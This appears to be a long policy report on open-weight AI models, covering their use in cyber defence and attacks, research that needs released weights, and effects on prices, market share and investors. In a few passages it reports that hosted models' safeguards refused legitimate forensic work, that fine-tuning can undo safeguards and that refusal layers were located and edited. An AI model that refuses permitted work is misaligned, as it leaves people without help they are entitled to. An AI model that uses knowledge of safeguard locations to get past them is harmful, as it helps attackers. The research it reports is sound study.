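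The first explanation seems sufficient for 2023, when the available open models were bad at hacking and few people had reason to use them. It explains less in 2026, because open models are now good enough for routine attacks. The lack of confirmed private cases is therefore probably due more to poor visibility than it was three years ago. Cheap, permissive hosted services are a competing explanation, since hackers who use them don't have to buy or rent hardware.

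### Defenders

In the clearest case of an open model doing a job that hosted models would not, the model was used for defence. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests, apparently because forensic work on an attack resembles an attack. Aspen Digital, a policy programme at the Aspen Institute, reports that the company had to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. Defenders who describe their work honestly may be refused, even though attackers can lie about having permission, as the man in Addis Ababa did.

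Most measurements of how much open models help defenders come from benchmarks. Aspen Digital cites evaluations by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 performed well against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at half the cost. That would matter to a hospital or a town council with a small security budget, but there seems to be no good count of how many attacks such organisations have stopped with open models.

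Someone also has to fix the flaws that a model finds. The best figures on this come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners searched for flaws with a hosted model, Claude Mythos Preview. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had confirmed 1,587 serious flaws in a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A free model that finds flaws also adds repairs without adding people to make them, while an attacker with the same model needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

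That backlog makes the autumn of 2026 hard to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, had argued that little had changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and that forecasts of crippling attacks looked wrong. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October", and there were more reports of hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for what is coming.

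The timing suggests a link, but hosted models, open models or people could have found the flaws. More disclosures also don't necessarily mean more damage, because many people who report flaws are trying to get them fixed. Lambert describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Epoch was testing what the model could do, but a criminal could have downloaded the same weights and looked for the same flaw.

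## What researchers did with the released weights

People who disagree about open models usually agree that they help research. Most of the benefit from publishing the weights has to come from research that is impossible without them, because a lot of other research needs only a model's answers, which a hosted model can supply.

### What needs weights and what doesn't

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight open model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. In 258 of them, researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. The shares below add up to more than 100% because many papers involved several such uses.

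| What researchers did with the model | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it | 67% | within narrow limits |
| Examined its internal workings | 27% | hardly |
| Compressed it to run on less hardware | 27% | no |
| Altered it in other ways | 16% | no |
| Continued its general training on large datasets | 8% | no |
| Combined it with other models | 8% | no |
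| Measured how it ran on different hardware | 1% | no |

For comparison, Miller and colleagues looked at 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3. In every paper, the researchers prompted the model without fine-tuning it. A separate search turned up eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, all through OpenAI's service. That service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data and showed researchers only a few summary figures.

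Researchers can do plenty of useful work just by prompting a hosted model, such as testing it for bias, measuring how well it writes code, or having it label data. Many prefer hosted models for this because the strongest models are usually closed and someone else runs the hardware.

Experiments are harder to repeat exactly on a hosted model than on downloaded weights, which stay the same. A company can retire a hosted model or, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*, change it without notice. Miller and colleagues describe researchers who tested ChatGPT's mathematics through its website. The researchers had no official information about which version was running and couldn't control how random its answers were. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that the conclusions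 of many experiments rest on assumptions that researchers can currently check only for open-weight models.

### Taking GPT-2 small apart

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the smallest GPT-2 completes one kind of sentence, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name's raw score was 3.56 higher, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in its favour (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

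GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. To find the heads that mattered, the researchers ran the model on a sentence and then on a copy with three unrelated names. They took one head's output from the second run and put it into the first, along a chosen path through the model. If the gap between the model's scores for Mary and John shrank sharply, that head was contributing to the answer. They started at the model's final output and worked backwards, at each step looking for earlier heads that fed the ones they had just found.

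The researchers found a "circuit" of 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average value, 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the two names remained.

A harder test showed that the explanation was incomplete. The researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two. The results were close for randomly chosen heads, but when the researchers searched for the combinations that made the two differ most, the difference reached 3.09, nearly as much as the original gap. Removing the main name-copying heads reduced the gap by only 5%, because other heads took over. The circuit also leaves out the layers that process each word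 separately, although the model can't do the task without most of them.

The circuit helped Wang and colleagues write sentences that cause the model to make mistakes. Adding a remark that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. They concede that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

This research needed the weights because no ordinary hosted service would have allowed these internal substitutions. It needed only the smallest version, so OpenAI's staged release did not delay it. Training a model of that size has since become so cheap that the published weights are valuable mainly because everyone can study the same model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used GPT-2 small and the same task, partly because the results could be compared with earlier findings.

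### How much the models memorised

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word, which can expose private details such as phone numbers. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how this changes with model size. It used EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and its GPT-J model with 6 billion, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text.

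The researchers gave each model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and checked whether its most likely continuation exactly matched the next 50 tokens (about 25 words). They did this for roughly 500,000 passages, deliberately including many that appear in the Pile hundreds of times. This inflates the overall level of memorisation but makes comparisons easier.

A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of memorised passages by 19 percentage points. Passages were also easier to extract when they were repeated in the training data or when the prompt was longer. GPT-J completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450, so someone using short prompts to check a model for private data would miss a lot of it.

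Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, whose training text was different, to check whether larger models were simply better at guessing. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. From a random sample, they estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. An earlier study had found only 600 memorised examples from GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text, but it hadn't prompted the model with that text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later extracted over 30 million distinct 50-token sequences from GPT-J by generating far more text.

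Carlini and colleagues then tested Meta's OPT models. Larger OPT models also memorised more, but even the one with 66 billion parameters had memorised less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. Meta had trained OPT on a cleaned-up dataset that only partly overlapped with the Pile. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cleaning had reduced memorisation or OPT had memorised other text instead, because Meta had published the weights without the training data.

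The main experiment used only the model's answers, so it could have worked on a hosted model, but the researchers needed the training text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) notes that the full details of LLaMA's training data aren't public either. Other questions need both data and weights. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) examines the internals of the smallest GPT-Neo to study how it stores passages known to be in the Pile.

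### Pythia's saved checkpoints

EleutherAI and its collaborators built Pythia, a set of 16 models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, specifically for this kind of research (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). They trained each size once on the Pile and once on a version with near-duplicates removed, keeping the order of the text the same across sizes. They also saved 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies of its weights at different points in training, for a total of 2,464 sets of weights. GPT-2 had been released with one set per model, and some OPT models with two.

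With the checkpoints and the exact order of the text, researchers could study how a model changes as it learns. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models memorise more of the text they see late in training, as several of them had expected. They gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32. Memorised sequences turned up at a steady rate throughout training, close to the Poisson distribution expected of random events. So a developer can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the beginning or the end. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting it at the beginning anyway, because the developer can then discover that the model has memorised it before paying for the whole training run.

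They also tested whether training text causes gender bias. They repeated the last 7% of training from a saved checkpoint, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. On a test of stereotypes about occupations, bias fell at every model size they tried, and the model with 6.9 billion parameters switched to favouring anti-stereotypical answers. Everything else about the training was identical, so the pronouns must have caused the change. It is less clear what this means for real use, because the test wasn't meant for models of this type and the team had to adapt it.

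A third experiment compared models' accuracy with how often facts appear in the training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to track this frequency about 45% of the way through training. Smaller models mostly didn't show the effect.

The Pythia models performed about as well as OPT models of the same size and far below GPT-4, which had come out the month before, but that hardly mattered for these experiments. Other groups have since used the checkpoints in their own research. *Hidden Holes* (2024), for example, studies how the geometry of a model's internal representations changes during training.

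### Alpaca

LLaMA came without its training data but was much stronger for its size. It could continue a text, but Meta hadn't trained it to follow instructions. On 13 March 2023, ten days after the leak, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) announced in *Alpaca* that they had trained it to do so for less than $600.

The Stanford team started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written. They used OpenAI's hosted model text-davinci-003 to expand the set to 52,000, with the originals as examples, for under $500. Then they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the generated data, which took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost under $100.

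In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answer won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89. This near-tie is weaker evidence than people have taken it for, because 179 comparisons, if treated as independent, fit a true win rate anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The five student authors did the judging, comparing single answers to fairly ordinary requests. Alpaca had picked up the style of OpenAI's model along with some of its ability, and Taori and colleagues found that it often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. In one example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

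The Stanford Alpaca project made instruction-following models much easier to study. According to Taori and colleagues, academics previously had no accessible model close to text-davinci-003. The team published its data and training recipe at once, reasoning that the benefits to research outweighed the risk of helping people with bad intentions. It later took down its public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but others could still use the recipe. Willison (2023) wrote in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that "things accelerate" once people can experiment with this technology.

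### Counting papers

Open models are common in research, though closed models still appear in more papers by some counts. *Position: Open and Closed Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) searched titles and abstracts on a large preprint site up to June 2024 and found 3,915 papers that named a closed model and 3,216 that named an open one; 933 papers named both. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counts 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 95% of which used one from OpenAI.

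According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), the open-weight share of papers that used only one family of models reached 44.0% in 2026. The recent growth came from Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while use of the older Western models Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers but accounted for 44% of the increase in open-weight use since 2023.

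Counts of citations and mentions overstate how much researchers depend on weights. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) counts about 15,800 citations of the original LLaMA paper, but many papers cite a famous model without using it. Researchers had used the weights in fewer than half of the papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed.

None of these figures measures how much research would have happened without a given release, and there are almost no good causal estimates. Language-model researchers became more active after LLaMA came out, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared within three months of it, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. If Meta had never published Llama 2, some of its users would have switched to Mistral's models, and others would have asked different questions.

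This kind of estimate is difficult even with good data. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) followed 168,553 authors to see whether they published more after they began writing with AI of any kind, not released weights specifically. It dates each author's adoption from the first paper that a detector flags as AI-assisted. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet object that busy months are more likely to contain a flagged paper, according to a summary of their critique by RITM, a research centre at Université Paris-Saclay. If the detector flags one paper in ten, a month with three papers has a 27% chance of containing a flagged paper, compared with 10% for a month with one. Adoption will therefore seem to coincide with a burst of work even if AI had no effect. A study of released weights could easily have the same flaw.

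### Do findings on old models carry over?

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so what researchers learn about it may not hold for the models people use. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in the next size up, which is about three times as large. A small set of heads also determined the answer there, but some of them didn't attend to the names. They compare their work to biologists' study of model organisms, which can lead to discoveries that apply well beyond one species. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show that the GPT-2 small circuit describes any other model.

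General trends seem to hold across model families more consistently than exact numbers do. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorise more in every family they tried. But a GPT-Neo model had memorised 53.6% of passages repeated 100 times, while a similarly sized model from Google's T5 family, which learns by filling in gaps, had memorised 3.5%.

More recent evidence is thin and mixed. Casper and colleagues, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe experiments in which removing dangerous biology from the training text greatly reduced what models knew about it. But a version of this filtering didn't work when another team tried it on OpenAI's gpt-oss. The difference could be due to the model, the filter or the amount of text removed, and Casper and colleagues say that developers often don't publish enough to make precise comparisons. Carlini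 and colleagues had much the same problem with OPT.

Old models can also become poor tests for new AI systems because the results about them are already published. Some researchers now build AI agents to do interpretability work and can check an agent's findings against the known GPT-2 circuit, but the AI already knows that circuit too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 describes the published circuit, apparently from memory, and credits it to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues worked.

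*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* is more optimistic. It counts over 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used LLaMA derivatives and reports that several of the resulting tools later transferred to proprietary frontier models. But it argues for a law that would require more such releases, and a few successes out of 60 would not show whether most of the studies' findings transfer. Nobody seems to have tested this systematically by taking a list of findings from older open models and trying to repeat them on current ones.

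Researchers can partly address the worry about old models by studying stronger open ones. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. This supports releasing models close to the frontier but does little to support releasing much weaker ones. The weaker releases have been most useful for developing methods and for questions, like those studied with Pythia, where control over the training matters more than the strength of the model.

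### Would supervised access have been enough?

A company could keep its weights private and still let approved researchers study the model under supervision. That would preserve its ability to stop misuse. The four projects above would have fared quite differently under such an arrangement:

- The memorisation study could have gone ahead almost unchanged if the company had also shared its training text.
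- The Stanford team could probably have done some of its work by fine-tuning GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, though nobody could then have inspected or altered the result freely.
- The GPT-2 circuit would have required an interface for reading and replacing the output of individual heads. A company could build one, but the services Miller and colleagues looked at offered nothing close.
- Pythia is the hardest to imagine, because researchers needed thousands of checkpoints and the ability to restart training from any of them.

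Safety researchers can sometimes make substantial progress with hosted access. Casper and colleagues note that several studies of how fine-tuning undoes a model's safeguards used developers' own fine-tuning services. Other work requires access to the weights. Miller and colleagues describe a team in Singapore that found the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models most responsible for refusing harmful requests, then edited them to resist jailbreaks. Knowing where those layers are could also help an attacker, which is an argument for supervision, but the team could not have tested its edits without changing the model itself.

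The access that companies have offered is a weak substitute for released weights, as the Grover team found with GPT-2 in 2019. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies may still monitor outside evaluators and can revoke their access. Evaluators often can't verify which version they are testing or whether the public gets the same one. Companies could solve much of this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version for several years and giving up the right to cut off critics. Miller and colleagues think companies have reasons not to open up much further, since deeper access could expose trade secrets.

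Anyone with a copy of LLaMA can still repeat Alpaca's training, but nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the comparison with text-davinci-003, because the company withdrew that model in January 2024.

Hardware costs also limit who can run open weights. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run the largest Llama 3.1 cost at least $200,000, even when the model is compressed, and those for DeepSeek's V3 at least $256,000. Few university groups can afford that, so many will rent machines or use a hosting company. They still keep some independence, because they can take the same weights elsewhere if the company changes its service. GPT-2 small runs on almost any computer, and nobody is known to have seriously misused it, so supervised access to a model that size would have added a lot of trouble for very little safety.

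### Faster progress for everyone

Researchers also use open weights to make AI cheaper and more capable, and those results are available to everyone. In 2022 university researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that needs much less memory for long texts. Miller and colleagues found that the FlashAttention paper had over 2,000 citations and that at least seven other papers in their sample used the method. EleutherAI used it to train Pythia, so research that made models more powerful also helped produce some of the best material for studying models safely.

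Weaker groups can use published weights to catch up, as many Chinese laboratories did with Llama. Miller and colleagues describe how researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry, one of which then beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Tan and colleagues complain that the techniques outsiders develop on open models often also help leading companies that keep their own models closed.

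A rival can also learn from a hosted model's answers, so keeping weights private wouldn't have prevented all of this. Alpaca depended on text-davinci-003 as well as on LLaMA, even though OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who warned that competitors could nearly clone a model this way. If a company stopped them from selling the copies, he expected the copies to appear on file-sharing networks. Still, the Stanford team needed a good base model, and without LLaMA it would have had to use a weaker one, such as GPT-J or OPT.

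Supporters of open release could reply that large companies would have found most of these improvements anyway. That may well be true of the leading laboratories, which have their own models to experiment on. The argument is less convincing for groups that could not have trained a base model, and those groups probably gained the most. Nobody has measured how much releases sped up anyone's progress. The counts in the table also don't show how much of the research served safety, because the fine-tuning category may include both a team that teaches a model chemistry and a team that studies how a model's safeguards fail.

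## Prices, market share and the response of rivals and investors

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can compete with the developer to sell access to the model. In theory, this makes AI cheaper for everyone, because competition pushes the model's price down towards the cost of running it and forces developers of closed models, whose weights nobody else can download, to cut their prices or offer something better. Many companies do host the same models, but the evidence that prices then fall to running cost is weaker. Closed developers have mostly responded by releasing better models rather than cutting the prices of existing ones.

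### Many sellers of one model

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models from dozens of companies. In 2025, 16 companies sold DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, counting Google's regional services separately, but they all charged the same price, which Anthropic presumably set.

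In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens (word fragments) for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Part of that gap could reflect quality, but in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open models were still 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence.

Nagle and Yue think competition between hosts explains most of the price difference. Open models with more hosts tend to be cheaper, but the correlation is only -0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in price. The causation could also run the other way, since small models are cheap to run and more companies can host them. Nagle and Yue also have no figures for what closed developers spend on running their own models.

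If competition worked perfectly, all hosts of the same model would charge about the same. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this by sending identical questions to competing hosts of six open models. For one small Llama model, the most expensive host charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. More expensive hosts generally answered faster, but they weren't reliably more accurate or more often available.

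In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host's accuracy was more than five percentage points below the best host's. One company's copy of Llama 3.3 did nearly as well as the others on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Hosts can get different results from the same model because they compress its weights to different degrees and run it with different software. Some of the cheaper hosts therefore offer a worse product, and customers can't tell which ones from the price list. Still, customers who tested the hosts and picked the cheapest good one would typically have paid half what the most expensive host charged.

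### Open models that cost nearly as much as closed ones

DeepSeek R1 launched in January 2025 at $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Moonshot AI priced Kimi K3 very differently in July 2026. The last column of the table gives the cost of running each model on all the tests in the Artificial Analysis index.

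| Model | Weights | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the full set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $6.00 | $640 |

The cheapest model in the table is closed. Kimi K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the tests on it cost only 29% less. It produced about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median for other models.

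Moonshot was the only seller when it set this price, because it did not release the weights until eleven days later. Even then, few companies had the hardware to host a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Publishing weights stops a developer from charging much more than it would cost a rival to run the same model, but that cost is high for a model that is this large and produces such long outputs.

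### Closed developers kept their prices

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked model versions on OpenRouter weekly from February 2024 to October 2026. Posted prices barely moved in the eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1, even though DeepSeek was charging about a tenth of what its competitors did. Overall, sellers changed a version's price in only 3.5% of weeks, and when they changed the prices of popular versions, they raised them as often as they cut them.

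Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year over the same period, after adjusting for differences such as speed. At that rate, what cost $10 one January would cost $2.90 the next. The fall happened mostly because developers launched better models for the money, while their older models stayed on sale at the old price and lost customers.

A typical frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. That figure combines open and closed rivals, so it doesn't show how much of the loss went to open models. In February 2025, the month after R1 came out, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet still accounted for 83% of paid revenue on OpenRouter. It lost three quarters of its share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing a successor.

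Closed developers might have launched their next models at higher prices if there had been no open models, so steady prices don't prove that open models had no effect. Nagle and Yue think cheap open models probably hold closed prices down, but nobody has observed the market without open models.

### How much more people pay for closed models

Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the summer of 2025 and took about 96% of the revenue. Customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than an open Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, even though the Qwen model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions, compared with 67% for GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00.

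Nagle and Yue estimated what customers could have saved. For each week from June to August, they looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and a benchmark score, and moved all their use to the open one. Depending on the benchmark and on how they chose the replacement, this saved 57% to 80% of all spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%. They applied the median to an estimate of the whole market for paid access to models in 2025:

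*$35.1 billion × 0.706 ≈ $24.8 billion a year*

The $25 billion estimate is very rough. OpenRouter handles around 1% of the market or less, and Nagle and Yue got the $35.1 billion by extending a survey-based estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year, assuming exponential growth. They concede that benchmarks may not measure everything customers care about and that some customers could have saved money by switching to a newer closed model. MIT Sloan describes the $25 billion as a saving for the global AI economy, but much of it would be a transfer from the companies selling closed models to their customers.

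Nagle and Yue also made the opposite calculation, which gets less attention but better measures the effect of the releases. They estimated what users of open models would have paid if those models hadn't existed and they had bought the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would have been 1.0% to 3.5% higher, an increase of $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This is probably too low, because it assumes that closed developers would have charged the same without open competitors. It also leaves out everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

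Customers have sensible reasons to pay the premium. Switching models takes work because companies adapt their instructions and software to the model they already use. A bank may want a supplier it can sue. Taboga points out that customers usually buy a complete service, such as a coding assistant with support and guaranteed uptime, and published weights supply only one part of it. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers. Other reasons are weaker. For example, Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed a foreign-trained model could leak their queries abroad even if they ran it on their own computers.

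Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week R1 came out and 62% a year later, but only 23% by July 2026. The fall began a year after R1's release, so R1 alone can't explain it. Use of the four companies' models still grew nearly fortyfold over the 18 months, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, because the whole marketplace grew more than a hundredfold.

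A 23% share of tokens could also still be most of the money. If everything else on OpenRouter was open and the average prices of 2025 still applied, closed models would have taken about 71% of revenue:

*(0.23 × $1.86) ÷ (0.23 × $1.86 + 0.77 × $0.23) ≈ 0.71*

The real figure will differ because prices have changed and some of the other models are closed too. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they can switch models by changing one line of code, and companies with large contracts mostly buy directly from the developer. Nagle and Yue argue that OpenRouter's customers should be especially willing to try open models, so the preference for closed ones may be stronger elsewhere.

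### Why downloads are a poor measure of use

Hugging Face's download data cover a longer period than OpenRouter's sales data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell steeply as hobbyists and online communities published their own models, many built on the image generator Stable Diffusion.

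Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of market shares. It would be 0.1 for ten developers with equal shares and 1 for a monopolist. The index fell for several years and began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 14% of downloads of recent models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of those downloads and American developers had 15.8%.

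Lambert and Brand also found that China had overtaken the United States, but by a much larger margin. In their count, Chinese models passed American ones in the summer of 2025 and had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, more than half of the total, compared with 723 million for American models. The margins differ partly because Lambert and Brand count only major language models, while Longpre and colleagues include image, speech and other models and, in their country figures, credit a repackaged copy to whoever repackaged it.

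Download counts can be a poor measure of how much a model is used. For example, the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, run some automatic tests that download Meta's smallest OPT model each time. Longpre and colleagues tried to remove this kind of noise by counting one download per user per day and, for most of their comparisons, ignoring models more than a year old.

Some models with many downloads have little paid use. By March 2026, people had downloaded Meta's Llama models 476 million times, more than any other family except Qwen. On OpenRouter, Llama models had 37% of open-model tokens in January 2025, but by August none was in the monthly top ten. DeepSeek's models, by contrast, handled up to 76% of open-model tokens in June 2025 but didn't pass Mistral's in total downloads until January 2026.

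Company figures are even harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February, a rate that would give less than a billion over six months. Downloads may have grown very fast after that, or the two counts may include different things. Alibaba also claims more than 300,000 derivative models, while Hugging Face's report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448.

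### What share prices did

Investors risk their own money on predictions of who will gain or lose from a release. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared share prices over a few days around the launches of R1 and Kimi K3.

| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | -1.5% | -1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | -3.0% | -3.1% |
| Nvidia | -17.0% | -4.6% |
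| Alphabet | -4.2% | -6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | -5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | -0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | -17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | no data | -35.1% |

The American market fell by about the same amount both times, but different companies fell the most. In January 2025, chip makers had the largest losses. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train R1's base model, while a widely cited estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. If good models needed so little computing, Nvidia might sell far fewer chips. K3 came with no similar claim about low training costs, and the largest falls in July 2026 were at Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that also publish open models and have few other products. The share price of Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, hardly changed.

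Taboga doesn't treat these falls as the effect of the releases. Both launches came during earnings season, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. It is even less clear that open weights mattered. Investors might have sold Nvidia just as quickly if DeepSeek had made the same cost claims about a closed model, and K3's weights weren't yet public during those three days in July.

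### What bond yields did

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared open and closed releases more directly. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi had found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around the releases of models that were mostly closed. Economists watch these yields because people who expect to be much richer, or not to be alive, have less reason to save, which should push long-term interest rates up. Björkegren added open models, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025.

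He looked at the 15 trading days before and after each release and estimated a separate effect for each day:

*change in yield on a given day = usual trend + effects of nearby open releases + effects of nearby closed releases + everything else*

The daily effects add up to a fall of 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points in 30-year bond yields around closed releases and a rise of 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The gap between the two was statistically strong in most checks, but in several of them the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the usual trend. The gap didn't seem to come from how good the models were, how far behind the best they were, or whether a Chinese company had made them.

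Björkegren suggests that open models might lead more kinds of companies to borrow and invest in AI, which would push yields up. Investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger. Inflation seems to explain part of the gap, because the gap was only about 0.15 to 0.18 points for inflation-protected bonds.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Each release has a window of 31 trading days, so the 47 releases make 1,457 days of windows in a period with only about 700 trading days. The average day therefore falls in about two windows, and the estimates rely on the assumption that the effects of overlapping releases add up. Companies may also choose release dates that coincide with other news, although the gap remained when Björkegren controlled for several kinds of news. He also looked at the share prices of American technology companies, but the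 results were too noisy to show whether open releases hurt those companies.

### Why companies give models away

Companies usually publish expensive models for commercial reasons. Many sell something that people need in order to use the model. Alibaba charges customers to run Qwen on its cloud, and Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, sells the chips that run almost everyone's models. Taboga compares this to open-source software since the 1990s. Microsoft first fought Linux, a free operating system, and later made money by running it for cloud customers.

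This strategy makes less sense for a company whose main product is the model. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026 and can still sell subscriptions and hosted access, but anyone with enough hardware can now sell access to K3 too. Meta published its Llama models for years, kept Muse Spark closed at its launch in April 2026, and by August was promising to open a later version.

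Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, built a theoretical model of this choice. A developer sets a fee and decides how much to disclose about its model. Another company builds a product on the model, gaining experience as it goes, and later has the option of switching to a new competitor. Openness makes the developer's model easier to build on, but it also makes switching easier. The developer's best strategy depends on how much that experience ties its customer to the original model:

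- If experience matters little, the developer will lose the customer anyway. It does best to open the model fully and charge a high fee while it can.
- If experience matters more, the developer keeps the high fee but discloses less, so that leaving is harder.
- If experience matters a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and opens up again, though not completely. Its customer then learns so much about the model that it stays.

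A law requiring full openness can backfire, because a developer that had been charging a low fee to keep its customer may decide it can't keep the customer anyway and raise the fee. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap", and it can disappear if customers can take their experience to another model.

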